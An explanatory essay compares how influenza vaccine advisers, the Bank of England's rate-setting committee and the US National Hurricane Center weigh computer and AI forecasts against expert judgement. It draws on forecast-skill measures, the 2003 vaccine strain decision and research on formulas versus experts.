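# Expert committees and algorithmic forecasts: influenza vaccines, central banks and weather services

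## How forecasts reach a standing expert committee

Some groups of experts repeatedly make the same kind of decision, such as which viruses to put in next winter's influenza vaccine, where to set a country's interest rate, or where to tell people that a hurricane will come ashore. Such a group is a standing committee, even if, as in a weather office, it is a roster of forecasters who take turns at one desk and follow shared rules. Increasingly, its members see a computer model's forecast before they issue their own. Weather services call the model's forecast "guidance" and the forecast they issue in their own name the "official forecast". A knowing departure from the guidance is an "override".

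At 4 a.m. on 8 October 2026, Hurricane Isaias was over the southern Gulf, and the forecaster on duty at the US National Hurricane Center had conflicting forecasts of its track. Physics-based models put the track farther west than AI models did. The Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026) explains that the forecaster relied on the two aids with the best track results of the year, the mean of Google DeepMind's AI ensemble (GDMI) and a weighted blend of models called HCCA. Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle.

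### Forecast, recommendation and decision

A forecast is a claim about what will happen. That morning's forecast put the centre of Isaias just inland, near the Alabama–Florida line, two days later, with winds down to 65 miles an hour. A recommendation is advice on what to do. The same bulletin advised people in the warning area to listen to local officials and leave if told to. A decision commits someone to act and to answer for the result. Local officials decided whether to order evacuations, and they would have to explain their choice if they emptied a town that the storm missed or didn't evacuate one that it hit.

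A forecast can arrive before a watch or warning. A day earlier, the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Isaias Advisory Number 3* (2026) forecast a hurricane by Thursday and an approach to the northern Gulf Coast on Friday, but no coastal watch or warning was in effect yet.

Influenza vaccine decisions involve more bodies. *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026), from the World Health Organization (WHO), describes three roles. WHO recommends the viruses, national or regional authorities approve the composition used in each country, and national public health authorities advise on the vaccine's use. Approval is a separate judgement, at least formally. For the European Medicines Agency's *Amended EU recommendations for the seasonal influenza vaccine composition* (2026), influenza experts from the member states heard the WHO surveillance evidence, concluded that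 the WHO recommendation should be followed, and then listed the strains that manufacturers may use.

The choice of vaccine viruses contains an implicit forecast that the antibodies they raise will recognise the viruses circulating next winter, a property known as antigenic match. Experts can get that forecast right and still be unable to act on it fully. In February 2026 WHO reported that a group of influenza B viruses, subclade C.3.1, was becoming more common in eastern Asia and North America. Every available sample grown in eggs had acquired mutations, and antibodies raised against egg-grown viruses recognised the circulating ones less well than antibodies raised against the cell-grown equivalent. WHO still recommended a C.3.1 virus for egg-based vaccines. If the result is poor, anyone evaluating that choice will have to ask whether the forecast was wrong or the mutations acquired in eggs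 weakened the match.

At a central bank, one committee handles most of the steps from forecast to decision. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bank of England staff propose a forecast and the Monetary Policy Committee publishes projections that a majority of its members accept as a reasonable baseline. The same committee sets the interest rate. But the forecast is only one of several inputs to that decision, and the Bank has recently been giving it less weight.

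### When one kind of error costs more

Suppose that evacuating a county costs 1 unit and prevents the entire loss of 20 units that a hurricane strike would otherwise cause. If the chance of a strike is *p*, evacuating costs 1 unit for certain and staying costs 20*p* units on average, so evacuating is cheaper on average whenever *p* is above 1/20. In general, if protection costs *C* and prevents a loss *L*, acting is worthwhile when *p* exceeds *C*/*L*.

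An official may therefore be right to order everyone out even when a correct forecast shows that the storm will probably miss. A neighbouring official whose evacuation would cost half as much as the loss it would prevent should wait until a strike is more likely than not. Both can read the same perfect forecast correctly and make opposite decisions.

The arithmetic also shows that a single best guess leaves out the probability of the less likely cases. The Hurricane Center draws a cone around its forecast track partly for this reason. It sizes each circle of the cone to take in two-thirds of its official forecast errors from the previous five years (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, *Forecast Verification Report*, 2026). For an Atlantic storm 48 hours ahead, the 2026 circle has a radius of 62 nautical miles, so in a third of past cases the storm's centre was farther than that from its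 forecast position. Isaias is a small example of acting on the less likely case. On 7 October, the Center issued coastal watches because of stronger and faster projections on the eastern side of its guidance, although its own track still lay west of GDMI and HCCA (EconoTimes, *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East*, 2026).

Economic forecasts raise the same difficulty, though less obviously. The Bank of England's headline forecast in recent years has been the mode, the most likely path for the economy. A committee that worries more about inflation overshooting than undershooting has reason to act on a risk that the most likely path does not show. Researchers can also build such preferences into how they score forecasts. Abiry and colleagues cite Coroneo (2025), who judged the Bank's inflation forecasts with measures that penalise some errors more heavily than others.

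### Three standing committees

WHO's Global Influenza Programme convenes an expert advisory group each February for the northern winter and each September for the southern one. The February 2026 consultation lasted four days, according to WHO's *Recommendations for influenza vaccine composition for the 2026-2027 northern hemisphere season* (2026), and regulators and companies use its results to develop, produce and license vaccines. The group's main difficulty is the lead time (the gap between a forecast and the moment it is about), because production takes months. It chose the viruses for the 2025–26 northern season on 28 February 2025. By the time influenza detections peaked in December, a new H3N2 subclade, K, was predominant in many countries, and antibodies raised against the vaccine's H3N2 viruses recognised it poorly. The influenza researcher Danuta Skowronski pointed out in CIDRAP's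 *WHO updates all 3 viral strains* that subclade K also appeared too late for the southern vaccine chosen that September. The group can wait for more evidence, but manufacturers then have to start later. It waited in 2019, naming most of the viruses on 21 February and the H3N2 virus a month later, according to the dated list in GISAID's *Human Influenza Vaccine Composition*.

Most central banks set interest rates by committee, supported by a large staff. The Bank of England has published quarterly forecasts since 1992, and its committee has used them in its decisions since 1997. The forecasts run up to twelve quarters ahead. Staff begin with models, mainly one of the whole economy called COMPASS, and use statistical models for the current quarter. They then add judgement at several stages, some of it their own and some at the committee's request. They usually do this because someone knows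 of an event not yet in the data or a fault in the model.

The National Hurricane Center works on a much more frequent schedule. While a tropical cyclone is active in the Atlantic or the eastern Pacific, a forecaster issues a forecast of its position and strongest winds every six hours, for lead times from 12 to 120 hours. The Center issues coastal watches about 48 hours before the expected arrival of dangerous winds or storm surge, and warnings about 36 hours before. It first used AI models in real-time operations in the 2025 season.

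| | WHO vaccine meeting | Bank of England | National Hurricane Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per year | 2 recommendations | 8 rate decisions, 4 forecasts | 538 official forecasts in 2025 |
| Lead time | About 10 months to the 2025–26 peak | Current quarter to 12 quarters ahead | 12 to 120 hours |
| Who decides | National or regional authorities, on WHO's advice | The Monetary Policy Committee | The Center on forecasts and warnings; local officials on evacuation |
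| When the truth is known | Within about a year | Months after the quarter, with revisions for years | Within days, settled by a review after the storm |
| Does the decision change the outcome? | Hardly which viruses spread; certainly how many people fall ill | Yes, by design | The harm, but not the storm |

Central banks are the difficult case in the bottom row, because acting on their forecasts can change the outcome. A hurricane forecast doesn't affect the hurricane, but a committee that raises interest rates because it foresees high inflation may prevent that inflation, and its forecast will then look wrong because the committee acted on it. The Bank of England deals with this by making its forecast conditional on interest rates following the path that financial markets expect, and on announced plans for government spending and tax.

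That has a drawback, since the published path may not be the one the committee thinks most likely. In an example from Abiry and colleagues, markets that come to expect a looser budget may also expect higher interest rates. The Bank's forecast then includes the higher rates, which slow growth, before it includes the looser budget that prompted them. An attentive reader could have predicted the resulting error.

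### Error, baseline and skill

The error of a hurricane track forecast is the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions. The Center measures it against a "best track", a smoothed reconstruction that its specialists draw up afterwards. For wind, the error is the absolute difference in speed. For inflation or growth, it is the gap between the forecast and the official statistic, but statisticians revise their figures, so an evaluator has to choose a version. In their chart of the Bank's inflation record, Abiry and colleagues use the figure as it stood twelve quarters after first publication. There is no equally simple measure for vaccine strains. Laboratories test how well antibodies from ferrets and from vaccinated people recognise the circulating viruses, and the results can differ from one virus to the next.

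A forecaster's error may be low because of skill or because the year was easy to forecast. Evaluators therefore compare it with the error of a baseline, a simple forecast that anyone could have made. The Hurricane Center's baseline for track is a model called CLIPER5, which uses the storm's current motion and the behavior of past storms, without data on the state of the atmosphere. A common baseline for the economy is the random walk, which assumes that the next value will equal the last one. For vaccines, the natural equivalent would be to keep last season's strains.

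Skill is the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than the baseline's:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

In the Atlantic in 2025, official 48-hour track forecasts missed by an average of 53.4 nautical miles, compared with 190.6 for the CLIPER5 baseline. The skill of the official forecasts was 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6, or 72.0%. Skill is zero when a forecast only matches the baseline and negative when it does worse.

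Wind speed forecasts from the same season show why the correction matters. The average official error at 48 hours was 13.7 knots, up from 10.0 over the previous five years, but skill rose slightly, from 39.4% to 40.7%. The baseline's error had also risen, from 16.5 knots to 23.1, because so many storms strengthened abruptly.

Measured skill depends on the choice of baseline. Some critics have argued that forecasters should be compared with a consensus of models instead of CLIPER5. Cangialosi and colleagues answer that CLIPER5 is a fair gauge of a season's difficulty. Between 1990 and 2009, its errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variation in official track errors at 24 hours, though only 23% at 120 hours. This is a reasonable defence of using CLIPER5 to compare seasons, but it does not address whether forecasters improve on the models. A forecaster who only copied HCCA would also have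 had a skill of more than 70% at 48 hours in 2025. Testing whether the expert adds anything requires comparing the official forecast with the guidance itself. The Bank of England's evaluators can make a similar comparison using a "hands-free" run of COMPASS, which shows what the model would have forecast without staff or committee adjustments.

Such contests are fair only if every forecaster is scored on the same cases, which the Hurricane Center calls a "homogeneous" comparison. The 53.4 miles above is an average over 148 forecasts. On the 135 for which all the main models were also available, the official error was 49.2 miles. GDMI, for example, was missing for the first two storms of the season, so comparing its average with the 53.4 figure would be unfair to the forecasters, whose average includes those storms.

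A fair comparison also limits each side to what it could have known at the time. The Center releases a forecast three hours after its nominal start time, but the main American global model takes about four hours to finish a run from that time. Forecasters therefore use the previous run, shifted to begin from the storm's observed position, and the Center scores the shifted version. At the Bank, evaluators re-estimate each rival model at every forecast date, using the data as they stood then, before later revisions.

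### What repetition makes possible

When a body makes only one decision, nobody can tell from the outcome whether its members were wise or lucky. Repeated decisions build a track record, which the National Hurricane Center can use to set the size of its forecast cone, notice when its forecasts tend to fall to one side, and give more weight to the forecasting aids that have done best that year.

The records contain less evidence than their totals suggest. In 2025 the Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts, but the season had only 13 tropical storms, and when one forecast of a storm is wrong, the next tends to be wrong too. The Bank's record from 2015 to 2025 covers 44 quarters, but its long-range forecasts overlap heavily and the period includes a pandemic. WHO's group has made about twenty recommendations in ten years, each for three or four viruses. The records also reflect the experts' tools,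 which change over time. The Bank replaced its main model in 2011 and has since reworked the new one, and Abiry and colleagues warn that past performance may therefore be a poor guide. The Hurricane Center's experience with AI guidance goes back only to 2025.

People disagree about what a body should do with such a record. One view is that the experts should treat the model's forecast as advice and override it when they see reason to. Another is that they should adopt the forecast of the model with the best record and leave it unchanged, except perhaps in rare, defined circumstances. A third is that they should not choose between expert and model, but should use a formula to combine several forecasts, perhaps including their own, with equal weights or weights learned from past results. The disagreement is partly about facts: how often experts know something decisive that the model does not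 take in, whether they can tell those occasions from the ones when they merely feel sure, and whether a ranking or set of weights based on past cases still holds after a new virus, an economic shock or a new version of the model. It is also about whether a public body can properly answer for a forecast that none of its members made and that, with some AI models, none of them can explain.

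## The case for leaving the last word to the experts

The first of these views, that the model should advise and the experts decide, has senior defenders at both the National Hurricane Center and the Bank of England. Wallace Hogsett, the Center's science and operations officer, defends it in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. He expects AI tools to multiply, but his answer to whether they will replace the forecaster is "a resounding 'no'". He argues that no model is or ever will be perfect, and that without experts to evaluate the tools and give the public a coherent message, "lives and property would be at greater risk". He adds that over many storms the official forecast beats any individual model. Readers can check that claim against the Center's yearly scores, though beating each single model is easier than beating a good blend of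 them.

Dan Brown, who runs the Center's operations division, told the news agency AFP that AI makes the hurricane specialist "more important than ever". eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that he thinks highly of DeepMind's model, which the Center added to some of its consensus aids this year. But he said single models can swing wildly from one run to the next, so somebody has to judge which models best capture a given storm.

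Huw Pill, the Bank of England's chief economist, gives experts a role that depends less on their skill as forecasters. In his foreword to the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), he writes that the Monetary Policy Committee's job is to meet the inflation target and that forecasts are "means to that end". A useful forecast helps members form a view, debate it and explain their decisions. On this view, the committee could keep the last word even if a model made better forecasts than any of its members.

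Statements like these run together four arguments, which need different evidence.

### Facts the model does not have

The psychologist Paul Meehl generally favoured formulas over expert judgement, but he also gave the best-known example against them in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and you then learn that he has just broken his leg. You would ignore the formula. It has no term for broken legs because too few professors in its data had them, but the injury is easy to verify and its effect on his plans is clear. In a broken-leg case, the expert knows a decisive fact that the model does not include.

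Brown's example is a storm's current structure. An algorithm, he said, "doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data" to work it out. AI weather models do use observations, because each run starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state. But Brown is partly right, because guidance can come from an earlier run, and an aircraft may have flown through the storm since. Economists face similar cases, such as when a rush of gold imports distorted some US nowcasts (model estimates of the current quarter) in early 2025.

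Whether such overrides improve forecasts on average depends on how often the expert's reason is sound. Suppose that an override with a sound reason cuts the error of a track forecast by 20 miles, while one with a mistaken reason adds 10. If *q* is the share of overrides with a sound reason, the average reduction in error is 20*q* − 10(1 − *q*) miles, which is positive only when *q* is above 1/3. In general, if a sound override reduces the error by *G* and a mistaken one increases it by *H*, *q* must exceed *H*/(*G* + *H*).

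Estimating those quantities would require forecasters to write down the fact behind each departure from the guidance before they knew the outcome, and evaluators to score those forecasts against the untouched guidance. If Brown is right, the forecasters' advantage should be largest just after an aircraft has reported, and probably at short lead times, before the storm's structure has changed much. A season's average can't show this pattern, because a few excellent corrections and many slightly harmful ones can produce the same score as no corrections.

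Experts also lose this kind of advantage over time, since modellers can build what was missing into the next version. Bank of England staff have improved how COMPASS treats energy since the price shock of 2022. Abiry and colleagues list badly calibrated judgement among the possible sources of forecast error. They also quote a recommendation from Ben Bernanke, the former US Federal Reserve chair who reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024, that staff regularly examine any variable whose forecasts are "consistently dominated by extra-model judgements". When experts make an adjustment every quarter, they have more likely found a fault in the model that someone should repair, or fallen into a habit, than spotted a rare event the model cannot account for.

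### Aims the model was not trained on

Developers train forecasting models to minimize errors, but the people who use them usually want other things as well. Hurricane forecasters, for instance, try not to issue tracks that jump back and forth every six hours. In a starker case, the 2003–04 influenza season, the experts had no prediction model, but even a perfect one would have left them with much the same choice.

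On 20 February 2003, the committee that recommended vaccine strains for the United States met in Bethesda, Maryland. According to the transcript, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee 94th Meeting* (2003), WHO had postponed its choice of an H3N2 virus six days earlier, because laboratories had recognised only in the previous couple of weeks that a new group of H3N2 viruses was becoming more common. These viruses, later called A/Fujian, shared two changes in haemagglutinin, the surface protein that vaccine antibodies mainly target. Antibodies to the current vaccine strain, A/Panama, tended to inhibit them poorly. Laboratories had already found the new viruses in Asia, Europe and North America. Roland Levandowski of the FDA reminded members of an H3N2 strain that had appeared in Australia in mid-1997 and spread widely in North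 America by that winter, too late to change the vaccine.

Switching to A/Fujian was the obvious answer, but manufacturers grew vaccine virus in hens' eggs, and nobody had a version of the strain that grew well in them. Laboratories needed six to eight weeks to make one, and manufacturers then needed about another month to prepare their seed stocks. Michael Decker, the non-voting industry representative, said that vaccine would certainly be late if companies did not have the virus by the end of March.

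Even with a virus in hand, manufacturers would not know its yield until the reagents for measuring it arrived, in May at the earliest. A/Panama itself had grown poorly when manufacturers first used it in 2000, and distribution had run two months late. Wyeth had since left the market, so only two companies made inactivated vaccine for the country. Sam Lee of Aventis Pasteur, one of the two, estimated that a single low-yielding strain could reduce the supply by as many as 20 million doses, when the country needed 70 to 80 million.

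The committee voted unanimously to postpone the H3N2 decision until mid-March, with A/Panama as the fallback. Robert Couch of Baylor College of Medicine said that, on the data so far, A/Panama was "not unacceptable", but that members were looking for something better. Some members also argued for keeping the existing influenza B strain because the H3N2 strain might be replaced, and introducing two new strains at once would put the supply at greater risk. A model that ranked B viruses by their likely antigenic match would not have taken into account how an H3N2 virus grew in eggs.

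No usable A/Fujian virus arrived in time, so WHO kept the old H3N2 component. European experts followed on 19 March, accepting the A/Panama virus for production "on the basis of cross reactivity and growth in eggs", according to EMEA's *Final EU Recommendations for the Influenza Vaccine Composition for the Season 2003/2004* (2003). The US committee made the same choice, and the FDA's *Influenza Virus Vaccine 2003-2004 Season* confirms that the vaccine contained the same viruses as the year before.

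The FDA's Jerry Weir later reviewed the decision for another federal advisory body, the National Vaccine Advisory Committee (2004). He said that roughly 10% to 20% of the H3N2 viruses had looked different, and that laboratories had no egg-grown variant until April 2003 and still no high-growth version in June. Nancy Cox of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had mentioned two egg-grown isolates from Japan at the February meeting, so the accounts differ on that detail, but neither describes a virus ready for production.

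A/Fujian then dominated the northern winter. Only 25% of 326 H3N2 viruses that laboratories characterised resembled A/Panama, according to the review *Universal influenza vaccines*. The review calls A/Fujian "unanticipated", which the FDA transcript contradicts, though the early evidence was thin. Other influenza viruses had dominated the previous US season, and only five H3N2 viruses from that season were available for *Whole-Genome Analysis of Human Influenza A Virus Reveals Multiple Persistent Lineages*. Two of them belonged to the same branch as A/Fujian.

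In February 2004, Cox could give the National Vaccine Advisory Committee only two early results on how well the old vaccine worked. A study of health workers at a Denver hospital had failed to show any protection, but it counted all flu-like illness, much of it caused by other germs. A French study estimated that the vaccine was 60% effective, but Cox had not reviewed its methods. These results are consistent with anything from a useless vaccine to a fairly good one.

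Whether the committee chose well depends on the alternative, so even an exact figure would not settle the question. Manufacturers made about 83 million doses of inactivated vaccine for the season. Suppose a usable A/Fujian virus had existed but grown so badly that they could make only 63 million. Those doses would have prevented as much illness if each had worked 83/63, or about 1.3, times as well. If A/Panama protected 40% of those who received it, an A/Fujian vaccine would have had to protect about 53%, which is plausible for a much closer match. It would have had to protect more if it had been delivered late. These rough numbers make the fear of a poor yield a debatable reason to keep A/Panama, but the committee also had a compelling reason, since there was no usable A/Fujian virus to manufacture.

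None of this required the experts to dispute a forecast. They could have believed that A/Fujian would dominate and still chosen A/Panama, provided they said so. Barbara Loe Fisher, the committee's consumer member, abstained on 18 March and urged officials to warn the public that the vaccine might not protect against the emerging strain. Her account appears in *Informed-Consent Advocate Says Government and Industry Should Release Flu Vaccine Effectiveness Data* (2003), a press release from her own vaccine-critical group carried by Infection Control Today. According to the release, the earlier vaccine had shown little protection against A/Fujian, but Weir described mixed results, with antibodies inhibiting some of the new viruses well. Fisher was right, however, that a shortage of usable virus did not justify being vague about the forecast.

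To show that an override served a different aim, a committee would need to record, before the season, the forecast it accepted, the constraint, and what it would have chosen without the constraint. Outsiders could then check whether the constraint was real. Officials could also write some aims into the calculation, as in the dose arithmetic, but people would still have to decide how much a late dose is worth.

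Like the broken-leg argument, this argument therefore supports an override only when the expert can say in advance which fact or aim the model leaves out. Neither argument justifies a committee adjusting a forecast just because it looks a little high.

### When the world leaves the training data

AI weather models learn from reconstructions of several decades of weather, and statistical models of the economy learn from data on past quarters. Both may forecast poorly in conditions unlike any in those records. The argument for experts is that they can reason about causes and notice when the old patterns no longer apply.

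UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's forecasts of mid-2021. Bank staff attribute about half of that error to the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. They also compared the Bank's forecasts over the past decade with those from two statistical models, a mechanical run of COMPASS, and a survey of outside forecasters. They found that none of these alternatives would have done better, though all the forecasts, including the Bank's, became less accurate after 2020.

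That is a respectable result for the experts. But if the argument is right, their advantage over the models should grow in unusual conditions, and a similar decline on all sides gives no sign of that. The experts also did not adapt quickly once the shock had passed. After 2022 the Bank's medium-term forecasts of inflation and wages were repeatedly too low.

Hurricane Melissa in 2025 is also evidence against a simple version of the argument. Hogsett calls it a very difficult storm to forecast, but the AI models identified its likely track and strength very early. He warns against judging a tool by one storm and says the traditional models did better in other cases. Those models solve the equations of the atmosphere, so they depend less on data from similar past storms. If an AI model fails in new conditions, the best correction may come from a physics-based model rather than a forecaster's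 intuition.

A fair test would define "unusual" beforehand, for instance as an energy price rise larger than any in the model's data. Evaluators who chose the unusual cases afterwards would be tempted to pick the ones that the model got wrong. They would subtract the experts' error from the model's in both unusual and ordinary cases, and a larger difference in the unusual cases would support the argument. Because such cases are rare, a central bank might wait decades for enough of them.

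### Someone has to answer for the result

Members of Parliament can ask Pill why he voted as he did, but they can't usefully question the COMPASS model in the same way. On 13 February 2026, he gave a parliamentary committee an account of his voting record (Pill (2026), in *Report to the Treasury Select Committee*). The front of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), which the Bank publishes under an Act of Parliament, names the nine people who set interest rates. Members at the Bethesda meeting also voted one by one on the public record.

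People who must answer for a decision should be able to reject the advice behind it. Otherwise they take the blame for a decision they didn't control. This is a claim about fairness and legitimate authority, so it can't be refuted by comparing forecast errors.

Accountability requires a named person with the power to depart from the model or stop using it, but it doesn't require that person to use the power often. People can also answer for a decision to rely on a model. The Isaias forecaster did so by publicly citing the track record of the two chosen aids, and an official who adopted one model's forecast for a whole season could defend the choice in the same way. Pill's own standard, that the public should judge his committee on inflation, would also let its members take their forecast from whatever source does best and still decide the interest rate themselves.

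The difficulty is greater when nobody can explain why the model produced its answer. Hogsett told the National Weather Service that researchers are still working on that problem and that he expects a more complete answer in a few years. Until then, a forecaster can cite the model's past accuracy, which is a good reason on most days but helps little when two models with similar records disagree about where a storm will land.

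Researchers could test part of this argument. Hogsett says that people need forecasts they can trust when they make decisions. A study could measure whether residents are less willing to evacuate when they learn that a warning rests on an unedited model forecast. Another could examine whether personal responsibility makes experts check more carefully or pushes them towards whichever forecast would be easiest to defend after a disaster.

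## The case for following the model

Meehl's professor with the broken leg comes from a book that otherwise argues for formulas. Meehl asked whether a trained person weighing the facts of a case informally predicts better than a fixed rule combining the same facts by arithmetic. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) counts about twenty such comparisons by 1954, and the rule did at least as well as the expert in all of them. People who want a standing committee to adopt the best model's forecast unchanged extend that result to hurricanes, viruses and inflation.

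### Formulas against experts

The earliest comparison concerned parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people released from three Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each of them, such as age, type of offence and work history, and gave one point for every fact in the person's favour. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 who had fewer than five. Grove and Meehl report that prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the tally covered everyone.

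Experts with more information than a model have not always made better predictions. In a 1943 study, Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of new students' grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and the student's school record. The counsellors had both, plus further test results, an eight-page form and an interview. Their predictions were as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

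The psychologist Robyn Dawes then showed how crude the formula could be. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) calls a weighted sum "improper" if its weights are not the ones that best fit past outcomes. Someone might set all the weights equal, or draw them at random while making sure that each fact counts in the right direction. They might also work out from an expert's past judgements how much weight the expert gives each fact, and use the resulting model in the expert's place. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes in five tasks, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

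| Task | Experts or other judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
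| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of an ellipse, from its size, shape and shade | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The models predicted better than the judges they were based on in all five tasks. Random weights did about as well as those models on average, so the judges' weighting added little. Equal weights did better still, and they beat weights fitted to past outcomes in three of the four tasks where the two were compared. Fitted weights are unstable when there are few cases, and Dawes suggests they need 15 or 20 observations per predictor before they do better than equal ones. By that standard, the twenty or so recommendations WHO makes in ten years would support a formula with only one fitted weight.

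Dawes mentions one published exception, a 1976 study in which loan officers judged which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and models of their judgements classified 72% correctly. A reanalysis with rescaled data reversed the result. Using only the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities classified 80% correctly.

One explanation is that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated the overall severity. The ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived. A regression on the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

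The same division of labour can cover aims as well as facts, which partly answers the complaint that a model ignores what a committee wants. In 1974 the Denver police proposed a new bullet and met strong opposition. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked policymakers what mattered, and they named stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts scored each bullet on those points, and the researchers weighted them equally. The city adopted a bullet that was better at stopping people and less likely to injure them than the one in use. Dawes notes that any weighting would have picked one of the same eight bullets, so the weights mattered less than this suggests. But the police and their critics had been arguing over which bullet to use, and the procedure separated what they wanted from what each bullet would do.

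*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the best-known tally. It covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour, with 617 comparisons between people and mechanical rules. Both predicted the same cases. The people had more information than the rule in most studies and never had less. The researchers took each study's median difference in accuracy and counted a clear win only when it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. By Grove and Meehl's count, the rule won 64 studies (47%), the people won 8 (6%), and 64 were roughly level. Other analyses of the same studies put the rule's share as low as 33%. The people's experience and training made little difference.

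*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006), a later review of mental health practitioners, found a similar pattern. According to Recht's summary, 52% of its 48 comparisons favoured statistics, 10% favoured the clinician and the rest were close.

Grove and Meehl would count ties between the formula and the experts in the formula's favor because it usually costs less. That makes sense for a clinic that could drop an expensive interview. The argument is weaker for the National Hurricane Center, which would need people on duty to write warnings even if they never changed a forecast.

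### Bias and noise

Inconsistency explains much of the experts' disadvantage. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate the point with teams at a shooting arcade. If a team's shots cluster to one side of the bull's-eye, the team is biased. If they scatter widely, it is noisy. For a set of forecasts, the two kinds of error add up exactly:

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

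Bias is the average error, and variance measures the scatter of errors around that average. Suppose a forecaster's wind speeds for four storms are wrong by +15, −15, +5 and −5 knots. The errors average zero, so there is no bias, but the mean squared error is (225 + 225 + 25 + 25)/4, or 125. A formula's errors on the same storms are +10, 0, +10 and 0 knots. Its forecasts are 5 knots too high on average, so its squared bias is 25. Its variance is also 25, and the two add up to a mean squared error of 50, well below the forecaster's. Anyone who noticed the bias could subtract 5 knots from each of the formula's forecasts and halve its mean squared error to 25.

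Some scatter comes from the storms, and no forecaster could remove it. A formula removes only the scatter that comes from the judge, because it always gives the same answer to the same numbers. People tend to underestimate how much judges differ. Executives at one insurance company expected underwriters' prices for the same case to differ by about 10%, but the prices actually differed by about 55%, according to Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*. Kahneman recommends a "noise audit", in which people who do the same job separately judge the same realistic case. Nobody needs to know the right answer, because the audit measures only how far the judgements differ. The Hurricane Center could run one by giving each forecaster the same past storm and the same guidance.

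Recht thinks the formula wins almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score. Suppose 100 past storms looked identical in the data and 30 of them strengthened rapidly. Under the usual squared-error score, the best forecast for every storm in that group is 30%. A forecaster who says 50% for some and 10% for others will do worse, unless they have information outside the data that distinguishes the storms.

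When experts insist that they have such a fact, Meehl proposed checking how often they have been right when they said so, and ignoring them if they still trail the formula. He concluded in his book that "always the actuary will have the final word".

Recht accepts Meehl's argument but stresses that it applies only to questions with a short list of possible answers, data that a machine can read, and a future that resembles the past. Even then, rules go out of date. Recht cites evidence that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades even though they lose their value within years. A central bank forecasting inflation in a pandemic does not meet these conditions, but hurricane forecasting meets them fairly well, since the Center forecasts similar quantities hundreds of times a year and scores itself on averages.

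### What happens when people adjust a forecast

A standing committee normally sees the model's forecast first and then decides whether to change it, an important step that the contests between experts and formulas leave out. Companies that forecast their sales work similarly. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Software first forecast demand for each product, and planners could alter that forecast before the company used it. The study compared both versions with actual demand.

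In three of the four companies, the planners' changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help more, and small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often moved the forecast in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales.

A plausible explanation is that planners made large changes when they knew something specific, such as a coming promotion, and small ones when a number merely looked wrong to them. If so, the study supports overriding the model, but only when there is a good enough reason for a substantial change. It also supports being suspicious of changes towards the result one would like. A committee could check its own record for the same pattern by sorting its overrides by size and direction.

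### Why people abandon a better model

People may abandon even a formula with an excellent record after its first conspicuous mistake. Dawes describes a hospital in Ann Arbor that stopped using a diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, although nobody had found a clinician who did better. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey produced this reaction experimentally in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants chose whether their pay would depend on a model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecaster.

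In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers found that participants were considerably more willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts, and that their forecasts were more accurate as a result. A little control seems to have been enough, since how much they could change the forecasts hardly mattered.

In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that lay people relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered, which is worrying for expert committees. But a forecaster who drops a model after it badly misjudges one storm is not necessarily making the same mistake, because a glaring error can be the first sign of a fault that does not yet show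 in the model's average record.

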